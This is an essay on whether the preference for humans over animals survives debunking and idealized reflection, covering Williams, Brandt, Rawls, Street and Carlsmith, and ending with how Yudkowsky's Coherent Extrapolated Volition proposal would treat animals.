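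In *The Speciesism Debate*, Hopster (2019) tries to resolve the stalemate in two ways, first by comparing the principles behind the intuitions. Singer's principle, that like interests deserve equal weight, fits the values of fairness and non-discrimination that people already hold. The rival principle, that it matters whether an interest belongs to a human, fits only favoritism, which people usually consider a vice in ethics. A racist could also say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man, and Kagan doesn't explain why that would be any worse.

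This helps Singer, but Hopster treats favoritism too hastily. People disapprove of it in judges and employers, yet they would think something was wrong with a mother who didn't favor her own child. So the comparison can't settle the matter until we know whether favoring humans is more like favoring one's own child or favoring one's own race.

Hopster's other tiebreaker is debunking. He thinks intuitions in favor of humans are a promising target because they are self-serving, in that people benefit from having them whether or not they are true. He also points to the correlation between speciesism and other prejudices. But he calls the evidence preliminary, and he has reservations about Jaquet's earlier argument from dissonance. That argument succeeds only if eating meat is the main reason people put humans first, and Hopster doesn't think Jaquet's findings show this. Meat eating might be one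 cause among several, and it is hard to estimate how much it contributes.

He also objects to how Jaquet defined the belief. If a speciesist is anyone who sees a morally relevant difference between humans and other animals, then even Singer is one, because he thinks that death is usually a greater loss for a being who is aware of having a future. This objection doesn't affect the argument from tribalism, which Jaquet states in terms of similar interests. The first objection does, because discrediting tribalism would not discredit any other, respectable reasons people may have for ranking humans first.

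### Williams on being important to us

Jaquet and his opponents both treat "humans matter more" as a claim that is either true or false. Williams thought people could put humans first without making any such claim. *The Human Prejudice* starts from the idea that there is no cosmic ranking of importance. Christians believed that God had a special concern for humanity. Bertrand Russell, who didn't believe in God, wrote gloomily about how small and short-lived humans are in a vast universe. Williams thinks Russell was still muddled, because humans can't fail a cosmic test of importance if no such test exists. Humans are important from their own point of view, and people who favor them need only mean that humans are more important *to us*.

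Critics reply that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams thinks the two work differently. Racists rarely believed that a person's color was a sufficient reason in itself. When challenged, they falsely claimed that Black people were less intelligent or less moral. But people who hear that human beings are in a burning building send help without asking for any further reason.

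Williams also thinks that further reasons wouldn't help. It isn't clear what human languages, literature and technology have to do with whether one may eat a pig. He doubts that we can make sense of the idea that it is "simply better" for culture to flourish than for other species to do the remarkable things they do. Even if we could, the spectacular variety of insects might be better than human culture. He admits that none of this proves that the preference isn't a prejudice, since it might be one so deep that people can't even produce bad reasons for it.

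But his point about the universe doesn't favor either side. A set of teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, observes that people who side with animals are also judging from a human point of view. They don't need the universe to agree with them any more than Williams does. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but reads him as accepting this. On Grau's reading, Williams has no real quarrel with someone who cares about sentience and not about humanity as such, and would only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his.

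Williams does attack one attempt to give them a firmer foundation. Some philosophers test moral judgments by imagining an ideal observer who knows about everyone's suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams argues that being this observer would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who took on all that suffering would want to destroy the planet. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu both objected that the observer would also take in everyone's happiness. Grau thinks the happiness wouldn't be much comfort, and that no sane being could bear the experience.

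Williams gives a good reason to think that nobody could grieve equally for every creature on Earth, but the observer doesn't have to feel pain to weigh it. A nurse can decide which of two patients needs morphine more without being in agony herself. People can likewise give equal weight to equal pains when they have to choose between them.

### The aliens who mean well

Near the end of his essay, Williams imagines that aliens come to Earth. They are disgusting to look at, but they mean well and are wiser and better informed than humans. In one version, they study the matter fairly and decide that the universe would be better off without human prejudices, so they plan to painlessly rid people of these and of some of their cultural peculiarities. In another, they decide after equally fair study that the universe would be better off without humans, and they plan to remove humanity altogether.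 The question is whether people should help them.

Someone who thinks that only impartial judgment counts seems to have no grounds for refusing, since the aliens are by hypothesis better at it than humans are. Williams thinks people could properly resist anyway. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an essay from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, quotes the one question he thinks is left to ask: "Which side are you on?" Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its way of life against people who want to absorb it. He says they act from the same loyalty to their species that people show when they give humans special consideration in ordinary life. He knows that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence, and he doesn't claim that every such appeal is good. But he warns that wanting to justify every aspect of humanity's hold on the world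 can come close to self-hatred.

Grau reports that Singer accepts the consequence. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removing humanity really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he thinks people should reject their tribal instincts and side with what is right. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because the question was whether resisting could be *morally* justified.

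I doubt that a person who fought the aliens would be doing wrong, and many readers will feel the same. But resisting your own extermination is very different from species discounting. A pig that understood what a slaughterhouse was would have just as good a reason to resist, and nobody would say that it was giving human interests too little weight. Humans are also weaker than the aliens in this case, whereas they have power over animals. If loyalty to one's species justified anything one did to others, less benevolent aliens could farm humans out of loyalty to their own kind, and people would fight them but couldn't say that the aliens were doing anything wrong.

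*Slandering Speciesism* defends loyalty to humans more ambitiously. Rules like "treat others as you would like them to treat you" depend on who counts as "others", and the paper proposes that people take this to mean the kind they most fundamentally belong to, their species. They are bound to other humans because humans are *their* kind, not because humans have some special quality. The paper adds that people have always treated being human as enough for full moral status, but not as necessary for it. For example, hardly anyone who watches *Star Wars* thinks that the aliens in the cantina don't count morally.

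That is a fair description of how many people think, but a less convincing reason to limit loyalty to our own species. Someone who asks what she most fundamentally is might answer that she is a thinking being or a creature that can be hurt, and biology doesn't determine which answer she should use when deciding how to treat others.

### Can anyone debunk a loyalty?

A man supports his local soccer club because his father took him to matches as a boy. If he had grown up thirty miles away, he would support its rival. This doesn't show that he has made a mistake, because he never claimed that his club deserved his support more than any other. But suppose he also believes that his club's players are more honest than the rival's. He has a good reason to doubt this belief, since he would have believed the same about whichever club he supported.

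If putting humans first is like supporting a club, Jaquet's account of its origins could be entirely true without undermining it. Such loyalty isn't a belief about a moral fact, so tribalism can't have made it mistaken. Hopster objects that having a concept of loyalty to one's species doesn't show that the loyalty is desirable. He is right, but he is demanding a justification, which Williams denied was needed, rather than offering a debunking argument.

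Most people who put humans first, however, hold moral beliefs about it and don't act from loyalty alone. The participants in *Humans first* said whom it was *right* to save, and Williams quotes people who speak of human rights, which they presumably expect others to respect. Jaquet's argument applies to these beliefs if it applies to anything. People who hold them could give them up and appeal only to loyalty, but they would then have to stop saying that vegetarians are mistaken about how much animals matter.

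Even bare loyalty depends on a moral belief once it affects other creatures. The soccer fan doesn't need anyone's permission to cheer, but if he throws a rival supporter out of her seat, he needs to think his loyalty entitles him to do it. Killing an animal for food is more like taking the seat than like cheering, so a person who does it out of loyalty to humans must believe that loyalty permits it. That belief could come from tribalism or from a liking for meat.

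Williams also thought that origins sometimes matter. He said the racists' reasons were bad partly because they were untrue and partly because they were products of "false consciousness", which served to hold up the system. By that standard, people should also be suspicious of their belief that cows hardly suffer if they adopted it so they could keep eating beef.

Without ideas like that, the loyalty may survive, but it no longer determines how much less an animal counts. Williams thought that human sympathies already extend to other animals, and that people have reason to extend them further. Grau finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing" and doesn't try to say how much weight being human should carry. So a person could accept everything in *The Human Prejudice*, always save the human from the fire, and still have no defense for what happens on a pig farm. Debunking can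 do little to undermine the basic preference for humans if it is only a loyalty, but it can do a lot to undermine the beliefs that make people count animals for so much less.

### Why a cultural origin is no safer

Someone who wants to keep believing that humans matter more than animals might hope that the belief is cultural. Jaquet's first objection to tribalism was that it evolved, and that objection doesn't apply to a belief people learned from their parents.

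Even if the preference for humans comes from culture and not evolution, it can still be debunked. A landowner might teach his children that the tenants are lazy, true or not, because it helps him justify low wages. A society that lives off animals has a similar reason to teach its children that animals matter less. If the children would have learned this whether or not it was true, the fact that they learned it is no evidence that it is true. Jaquet's argument from dissonance is already a debunking argument of this kind, since it depends on what people eat and not on any inherited bias against animals.

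Some cultural beliefs come from good sources. People learn from their culture that germs cause disease, and they are justified in believing it because scientists would have noticed if it were false. Evolution also gave people eyesight, which is mostly reliable. So knowing that a belief is evolved or cultural doesn't tell you whether to trust it. That depends on whether the process that produced the belief would have produced a different one if it had been wrong. If societies had come to put humans first after hearing the best arguments on both sides, the cultural explanation would support the belief. But herding, church teaching and the taste for meat don't look much like that kind of weighing of arguments.

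Opponents of species discounting have to pass the same test. Concern for animals grew in England among townspeople who kept pets, and who perhaps found it easy to condemn cruelty because they no longer had to slaughter animals themselves. This doesn't show that the townspeople were wrong, but opponents of discounting can't simply assume that their own culture improved people's moral judgment while every other culture distorted it.

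A loyalty might even be harder to keep if it is cultural. The soccer fan can accept that he got his loyalty from his father, but he might feel differently if he found out that the club had paid his father to bring him.

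## Brandt's test and other ways of idealizing a person's values

Someone might give up a preference after learning where it came from. She might also give it up after finding out that pigs feel more than she thought, or noticing that she judges similar cases differently. Philosophers have proposed several procedures for working out what a person would value after correcting such mistakes. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described one that favors evolved preferences over cultural ones, though less than it first appears to. Most of the other procedures don't favor them.

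### Cognitive psychotherapy

David Hume thought reason could criticize a desire only if the desire rested on a false belief or led someone to choose the wrong means. Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't being unreasonable. Brandt thought facts could do more, because psychotherapists change what their patients want partly by getting them to think about facts.

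Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" uses only the parts of therapy that deal in facts and logic. A person undergoing it repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt doesn't allow anyone to influence her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques, because these could introduce someone else's values. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), the information includes whatever she could learn from the science of her time, and she has to consider it while alert, in plenty of detail and without doubting it.

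Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. Under the definition that Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire the person doesn't have yet also counts as rational if the treatment would produce it. So concern for pigs could be rational for someone who feels none now.

Brandt is mainly interested in intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. A woman who cares little about injured pigs because she thinks they hardly feel pain may have no intrinsic preference for humans, since she might care a great deal if she changed her mind about their pain. Species discounting, which means giving an animal's pain less weight because of its species, is harder to correct because it doesn't depend on beliefs about how much pain the animal feels.

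Suppose this woman eats pork and discounts by species. To test her preference, she would spend time every day for several weeks picturing how pigs live and die on farms and going over what scientists know about their pain. She would also picture what pork adds to her life and what farmers would lose if people stopped buying it. Nobody would tell her that the farms were cruel. If she then came to care about equal pains equally, her discounting would have been irrational in Brandt's sense.

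Nobody has run Brandt's test. Participants in *Humans first* read that a human and a chimpanzee had the same mental capacities, and most still chose the human, but they read this once in an online survey, which is very different from weeks of vivid reflection. In the experiments by Jaquet and Cova, people who had read about ethical reasons not to eat meat agreed more strongly that human interests come first. This doesn't show that Brandt's test would have the same effect, because he wouldn't have let participants read ethical arguments.

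### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt describes four kinds of desire that are likely to fail his test, and Piper gives an example of each in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

Some desires rest on false beliefs. A man wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be rich, then learns they would rather he was happy. Someone who discounts pigs' pain because they think pigs barely feel it is making the same kind of mistake, if pigs do feel it.

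Others come from advertising or cultural bias rather than experience of the thing itself. People may look down on a low-prestige job they would enjoy if they tried it. Similarly, a child may learn from adults that pigs are food without ever getting to know a pig.

People also generalize from unusual examples, as when someone bitten by one dog assumes that all dogs bite. Finally, severe deprivation in childhood can produce an exaggerated desire later, so a person who grew up poor may spend her life accumulating money. Someone who often went hungry as a child might care more about having meat to eat than she otherwise would.

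Brandt explains the effects of his therapy with a theory of conditioning, in which people come to like something because they associate it with something they already like. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper illustrates this with a baby who associates condensed milk with being cared for. He grows up craving condensed milk so much that he neglects his friends. If he keeps reminding himself that milk and care are different, the craving should weaken, but his desire to be cared for should not, because he never learned it by association.

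This example is the best support for the claim that an evolved preference would outlast a cultural one. If the preference for humans is unlearned, it resembles the desire for care. It doesn't depend on a mistaken association, so the therapy has nothing to undo. But if people prefer humans because adults taught them that animals are there to be used, the preference is more like the craving for milk. Facts about pigs might then weaken it, and Brandt specifically regards desires of this kind as suspect.

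### Weaknesses in the case for evolved preferences

Brandt objects to culturally instilled desires only because people acquire them without the relevant experience. His objection hardly applies to a farmer's daughter who has fed pigs since she was four and who learned from her parents that people may kill them. She learned her attitude the same way a city child does, but she knows much more about pigs than most vegetarians do.

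He also accepts that people may learn some desires so firmly in early childhood that no amount of reflection removes them. These desires are rational by his definition, so a preference learned from culture can pass the test if people learn it early enough. At the age of nine, American and Polish children still favored humans much less than adults did. If the strong adult preference is learned, people seem to learn it fairly late, so reflection may remove it more easily than something they learned as toddlers.

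Brandt had to limit his test to keep it from classing too many desires as irrational. Almost any learned liking, even for Christmas carols or one's own mother, might weaken if a person kept dwelling on how she had acquired it. Brandt therefore counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would diminish it. Piper replies that this is no real limit, since what would happen is just as hypothetical as what could happen. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, also finds Brandt's definition unsatisfactory, mainly because it depends on "would". Piper's reply seems too harsh. A sturdy glass dropped on a carpet could break but probably wouldn't, and you can find out by dropping a few. Nobody has run a comparable test on people's attitudes to animals.

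A desire's survival also may not count in its favor. Sennett describes an alcoholic who knows that drinking has lost him his family, his job and his friends, and who still wants to drink. Brandt has to call that desire rational, because the facts don't remove it. If an evolved preference for humans survived in the same way, we would learn that it was hard to remove, but the person who had it might still wish to be rid of it.

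A desire that disappears after exposure to information wasn't necessarily based on misinformation either. Someone who watched films of open-heart surgery every day for a month might come to dread having the operation, even though she knew it would save her life. Films of slaughterhouses might likewise put her off pork by disgusting her rather than informing her. Sennett asks why Brandt rules out relaxation techniques but allows vividness and repetition, since none of these seems to be a matter of facts and logic. He also points out that drugs and conditioning can change desires.

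### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a procedure that relies less on psychology. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he recommended starting with one's moral judgments, looking for general principles that explain them, and then adjusting both until they agree, a result he called reflective equilibrium. A person using this procedure can reject a judgment that conflicts with too much else she believes, even if she still feels strongly drawn to it, whereas Brandt's test asks whether the feeling fades.

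According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, most philosophers who use the method admit only "considered" judgments, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. Taken strictly, the last condition would exclude nearly everyone's judgments about farm animals, because most people would have to change their diet if they decided that pigs mattered as much as humans. But it would also exclude most people's views about taxes. The philosopher David Lewis would have admitted all of a person's opinions and used the method to decide which to keep.

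A woman might start this process with four convictions. She thinks a severely impaired human matters as much as any other human, and a human matters more than a pig even when their interests are equal. She also thinks race doesn't affect how much anyone matters, because it is merely biological, and a peaceful, intelligent alien would matter as much as she does.

No simple principle fits all four comfortably. If mental capacities determine how much someone matters, the impaired human matters less than the alien. If species determines it, the impaired human is protected but the alien may not be, and the woman has to explain why species is different from race. If equal interests always count equally, she has to give up only her preference for the human over the pig. Kagan's modal personism, which gives weight to anyone who is or could have been a person, fits all four fairly well, but it would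 no longer do so if a therapy could turn pigs into persons.

What a person gives up in reflective equilibrium depends on which convictions she is surest of and how much she is willing to revise. In a "narrow" equilibrium she would only smooth out inconsistencies in her initial judgments, so she would very likely still put humans first. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, she considers every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, and her views might change as much as in a religious conversion. The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks a person's initial commitments should still have a presumption in their favor. If Elgin is right, that presumption covers the preference for humans, whether it evolved or was learned.

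The origin of the preference can still count as evidence. A wide equilibrium includes a person's beliefs about psychology and evolution, so she can take a debunking argument into account. But she should not count the same conviction twice. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, requires background theories to have some support of their own. If she defends her preference by saying that humans have a special dignity, but believes in this dignity only because she thinks humans matter more than pigs, the theory gives her preference no additional support.

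### Better-informed selves

Other philosophers replace the patient in Brandt's therapy with an adviser. Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what a much better-informed version of her would want for her. This adviser knows all the relevant facts, including those that scientists haven't discovered yet and those that the actual person could never take in. Michael Smith uses a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do. He also expects that fully rational advisers would all end up wanting the same things. If he is right, a person's initial bias toward humans wouldn't change what her adviser ended up wanting.

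Railton's account concerns a person's own good, and it would have to be extended to cover how much she should care about pigs. On the extended account, how she should treat pigs depends on how a version of herself who knew everything relevant about them would want her to treat them. This informed self would know exactly how much pigs suffer, so any part of her preference for humans that depended on a mistake about this would disappear. She would also know whether the preference had evolved. But she might know all this and still care more about humans, because no fact about a pig's pain determines how much weight she should give it.

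The philosopher Don Loeb, as summarized by MIT OpenCourseWare, poses a dilemma for views of this kind, which appeal partly because they base a person's good on her own desires. An adviser who knows only what the actual person could take in may miss something important, but the desires of an adviser who knows everything may no longer be recognizably the person's own. A woman who knew from the inside what it was like to be each of a million pigs might care about them enormously. It isn't obvious that her concern would show what the original woman *really* valued, any more than the values of a saint she had never met would.

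### Starting from different values

Sharon Street avoids the stranger by staying close to what a person already values. She is a constructivist, so she thinks correct answers about what to value depend on what follows from some point of view, not on facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. For Street, that point of view is the individual's own. Walden quotes her as saying that a person's reasons depend on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". According to Walden, this implies that if someone cares nothing for the suffering of others, and can maintain that attitude coherently, nobody can say that person has a reason to relieve it.

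Not all constructivists accept this. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything has to value "humanity", in herself and in everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that she means the capacity for rationality, so a rational alien would have humanity, and species membership would not matter in itself. Her argument seems to lead to priority for beings with that capacity, whatever people evolved or learned to prefer.

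On Street's view, two people can reflect perfectly and still disagree about whether to favor humans over pigs. One starts out caring about humans as such, and his other values fit with that. The other cares most about not ignoring anyone's suffering for arbitrary reasons, and realizes that her habit of discounting animals violates this. So he should keep the preference for humans, and she should give it up. Whether the preference came from evolution matters only if they care about that. Street also denies that there is a moral truth independent of what people value, so Jaquet's objection that evolution doesn't track the truth would lose most of its force.

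It may be hard to say what follows from anyone's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) argue that even "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" doesn't follow from Ann's own practical point of view or from that of a generic agent. If they are right, it would be even harder to derive from either one how many pigs' headaches equal one of Ann's.

The table applies each procedure to species discounting, first assuming that it is an evolved disposition and then assuming that people learn it.

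| Procedure | If the preference evolved | If people learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's therapy | Likely to survive, except for any part that rests on false beliefs | Likely to weaken if people learned it late or secondhand, but not if they learned it firmly in early childhood |
| Reflective equilibrium | Survives if it fits the person's other convictions better than the alternatives do | The same |
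| Better-informed adviser | Survives if the adviser would still want it | The same |
| Street's constructivism | Survives if it coheres with the person's starting values | The same |

Only Brandt's procedure gives the preference's origin a direct role. In the other three, the origin matters if it changes how confident a person is in the preference or how well it fits with the rest of her values.

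### Does the evolved part survive and the cultural part dissolve?

Reflection can lead people to reject evolved attitudes as well as cultural ones, so Brandt's best case doesn't support a general rule that reflection removes whatever culture added and leaves whatever evolved. If Buchanan and Powell are right, people evolved a tendency to become hostile to foreigners when they feel threatened. Many people who notice this tendency in themselves disown it. A man who feels uneasy when he hears a strange language on the bus may decide that his unease is no reason to vote against immigration, even if he never stops feeling it.

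Some norms of honesty, by contrast, are learned and still tend to survive reflection. People may have evolved to be honest with friends and relatives, but they had to learn to be honest with tax officials, insurance companies and the readers of scientific journals, because these institutions are at most a few thousand years old. A scientist who learns that her scruples about data come from her training won't usually conclude that she may make up results. She can see what the norm is for, she relies on other scientists to follow it, and it fits her other beliefs about fairness.

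Some evolved attitudes survive reflection, such as parents' love for their children, and some cultural ones don't, such as the belief that a gentleman has to fight a duel when insulted. Perhaps evolved attitudes survive more often, but nobody has counted, and the answer would depend a good deal on what one chose to count. Four other things seem to matter more than an attitude's origin.

It is easiest to see whether an attitude relies on false beliefs. Duelers thought a man who refused to fight was a coward, and the custom looked foolish to people who stopped believing this. Some discounting of animals relies on underestimating their minds, and should shrink as people learn more. But the children and adults in the boat dilemmas rated animals' minds similarly and still made very different choices, so better information about minds would probably not remove the whole preference.

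A person doesn't necessarily endorse an attitude that survives reflection. The alcoholic doesn't endorse his craving, even though it survives everything he knows about it. Learning where an attitude came from doesn't always make a person disown it, either. Piper points out that a rich woman who reflects on her childhood poverty may become prouder of her wealth. A farmer who learns that his attitude to animals comes from ten generations of herders might feel proud of it too.

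Whether people keep a preference after reflection also depends partly on how well it fits their other values. Xenophobia conflicts with most people's belief that nobody chooses where to be born. The preference for humans raises a similar conflict, because nobody chooses a species either. But it also gets a good deal of support from convictions that few people would give up, such as the belief that a severely impaired child matters as much as her brother. Kagan, Jaquet and others disagree about whether that belief requires species discounting.

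Finally, the result of reflection may depend on whether the cues that trigger an attitude are still present. Someone who thinks about foreigners during a war may well reach a different conclusion from someone who thinks about them in peacetime with the same facts and arguments. For attitudes to animals, the important cue may be the label "food". In the tree kangaroo experiment, that label alone lowered people's concern for an animal they had never heard of. A person who reflects on pigs but eats pork every day still gets that cue. Rawls would want her to reflect when she isn't frightened and has nothing to lose, but he doesn't ask her to stop eating meat first.

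### An invented example: a discount of 100 to 1

Numbers make it easier to see how these considerations work together. The following case is invented, and no study has measured any of the figures. Marta treats an injury to a human as 100 times as important as the same injury to a pig. Three things produce this ratio, and they multiply:

5 (beliefs about minds) × 4 (group loyalty) × 5 (dissonance) = 100

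She believes that a pig feels only a fifth as much pain from the injury as a human would. She gives a human four times as much weight out of loyalty to her own kind. And she gives pigs a fifth of the weight she otherwise would because she eats them and wants to feel all right about it. The first factor is a belief about how much is at stake, so only the last two are strictly species discounting, and together they favor the human 20 to 1.

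| What Marta corrects | Minds | Loyalty | Dissonance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 to 1 |
| Her beliefs about minds | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| Her beliefs and the dissonance | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The dissonance only, because her beliefs were true | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 to 1 |

Suppose that her loyalty evolved, and that she got her beliefs about pigs from her parents and the dissonance from her diet. If pigs feel as much as humans do, the first two corrections remove the cultural parts of her preference and leave the evolved part, at 4 to 1, but not because of where those parts came from. Her beliefs go because they are false, and the dissonance goes because she wouldn't endorse caring less about an animal so that she can enjoy eating it. If pigs really do feel a fifth as much, that factor stays, even though she learned it from her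 parents. The loyalty stays only if she endorses it. If she decides that it is too much like racism, she ends up at 1 to 1, even though the loyalty evolved. If she had instead learned it from a teacher who admired the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, she could still endorse it and stay at 4 to 1.

How much the corrections change what she does depends on the choice she faces. Suppose the suffering of the pigs she eats would matter 50 times as much to her as her enjoyment of pork if humans were suffering it. At 100 to 1, the pigs' suffering matters half as much as her enjoyment, so she goes on eating pork. Once she corrects her beliefs about minds, it matters 2.5 times as much, which is enough to make her stop if she acts on her values. After she gets rid of the dissonance, it matters 12.5 times as much. But if a human and a pig were in equal danger, she would save the human at every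 ratio in the table except 1 to 1.

In real life the three factors would probably affect one another. In the experiments on the meat paradox, people who expected to eat meat attributed less mind to animals, so some of Marta's beliefs about pigs may come from her wish to go on eating them. If all of them did, she could become a vegetarian for her health and drop from 100 to 1 to 4 to 1 without reading anything about pigs. But if she learned the facts about pigs and kept eating them, she might need a better excuse, and the dissonance factor might grow from 5 to 10. Her ratio would then be 4 × 10 = 40 to 1, instead of the 20 to 1 we expected from the table.

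### When the order of reflection decides

Someone still has to say which corrections Marta should make and in what order. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a uniquely right way to do this. He discusses a view he had found attractive, that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. But if the idealized person's attitudes *make* something valuable, nobody can choose a procedure for idealizing her by checking which one gives the right answers, because there are no right answers until someone has chosen a procedure.

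One of the three ways out that Carlsmith considers is to pick a procedure that doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes, such as giving the person full information. Full information would correct Marta's mistakes about pigs, but she would still have to decide whether to keep her loyalty. Philosophers often add that she should be calm, imaginative or empathetic, and Carlsmith asks what justifies these additions. More empathy would presumably help the pigs, and more weight on her settled convictions would help the humans, so anyone who adds either is already taking a side. Williams would have said much the same about any supposedly neutral standpoint.

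Marta might instead use whatever procedure she favors, but she may be torn about that too. Suppose she feels loyal to humans and also wishes she were impartial. Many philosophers would let the wish overrule the feeling because the wish is a desire about her desires. Carlsmith points out that both are just desires, and that it isn't clear why the one about desires should win. Marta could also favor the wrong procedure. If she favored one that let her make up her mind now and never think about pigs again, most people would say she was making a mistake.

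The remaining option is to use the procedure that Marta would favor after idealization, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Many procedures would also lead Marta to approve of them afterward. Someone who brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could easily make her grateful for it.

The order in which people learn things may also matter, since people who eventually read all the same books might end up with different values if they read them in a different order. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who knows that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He thinks of this as brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would believe that he had come to see the truth.

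This could easily happen to Marta. Suppose she visits a pig farm in the spring, stops eating meat, and reads Williams in the fall. By then she no longer needs to defend eating meat. His talk of loyalty reminds her of the excuses she used to make, and she settles at 1 to 1. Now suppose she reads Williams in the spring instead. She is impressed, and comes to think of standing by other humans as part of who she is. When she visits the farm in the fall, she is horrified and gives up pork, but her loyalty doesn't seem to her like an excuse, and she settles at 4 to 1. She has the same genes, upbringing and information in both cases, and each time she is sure she thought it through properly.

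Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge if people reflected long enough. If they don't, he thinks partial agreement may still be good enough for many purposes. For example, none of his own plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats. Marta's two selves agree that pigs feel pain, and that she shouldn't pay for them to suffer so that she can have a slightly nicer lunch. They disagree about whether to save the human first when everything else is equal. Carlsmith thinks that in a case like this she can't discover which self is right about her values, and has to choose which one to listen to.

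## Coherent extrapolated volition and the place of animals in it

Marta's two idealized selves disagree about whether to save the human first, and billions of other people's idealized selves might disagree with both. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to combine all their views. He suggested giving a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected further. Animals have no say in CEV, so their treatment would depend on what people came to want.

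### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and wants to help him won't simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolation" for working that out.

Yudkowsky asks what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's, or the belief that pigs hardly feel pain, if that belief is false. Thinking faster would let people notice better solutions they now miss for lack of time.

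The condition about the people we wished we were excludes desires that come from motives we reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve and made up the reason. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky should leave out a woman's low opinion of cows if she holds it only so that she can enjoy beef and would rather not fool herself.

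Growing up together matters because people change one another's minds. The AI would also have to predict people's conversations and friendships, because Yudkowsky doesn't want it to predict what each person would become alone.

Such predictions will often be uncertain, which Yudkowsky calls "spread". Marta's loyalty to humans depended on whether she read Williams before or after visiting a pig farm. If the AI couldn't tell which she would do first, it should leave open whether she would stay loyal to humans. She would want pigs not to suffer for slightly better meals in either case, so the AI could still act on that.

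The AI would then look for wishes that many people share. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%. He also wanted to require less agreement for preventing something than for bringing it about, so closing factory farms would presumably need less support than providing veterinary care for every pig. Later in the same text he partly withdrew these rules, because they could make it too hard for people to replace his first design with a better one.

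### Only humans are asked

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky limits it to the humans alive at the time. He intends CEV only as a first step, and says the majority could choose to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages, along with sending children to school, among the ordinary practices that people might one day recognize as crimes. So he doesn't assume that people are right about animals now, but under his proposal a caged chimpanzee's wish to get out would count only if enough humans came to care about it.

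Membership in the base doesn't depend on mental capacities. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret reports Yudkowsky's later view that leaving out humans who have no power over the project would be unfair. Moret suggests that these include children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. The base would therefore include a cognitively impaired human but not an equally capable chimpanzee.

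Most participants in *Humans first* made a similar choice, but Yudkowsky makes it for a different reason. He wants a rule that people with opposing values could accept before anyone knows the result, so that they have no motive to fight over the AI. He also thinks the AI's programmers deserve no more influence than anyone else, though he admits that letting humanity decide is itself a decision.

Being left out of the extrapolation could be disastrous even for beings nobody hated. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to care about others after extrapolation. The remaining 80% might approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm anyone voting on it. He calls this a real possibility. Pigs would be in much the same position as these victims unless people turned out to care about them. Yudkowsky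 refuses to prevent such an outcome by writing in a list of rights, because he expects to get some of them wrong. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project.

### Would a shared bias add up?

When one person reflects, the origin of her preference matters directly only in Brandt's procedure. It might also matter in CEV, because the AI acts only on wishes that enough people share. Yudkowsky thinks hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

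Someone could argue from this that an evolved preference for humans would carry more weight than a cultural one. Nearly everybody would share an evolved preference, so their wishes would reinforce one another, whereas different societies probably would have learned different versions of a cultural one, which might cancel out. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion about animals, but in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) he defends the premise that nearly everybody shares what evolved.

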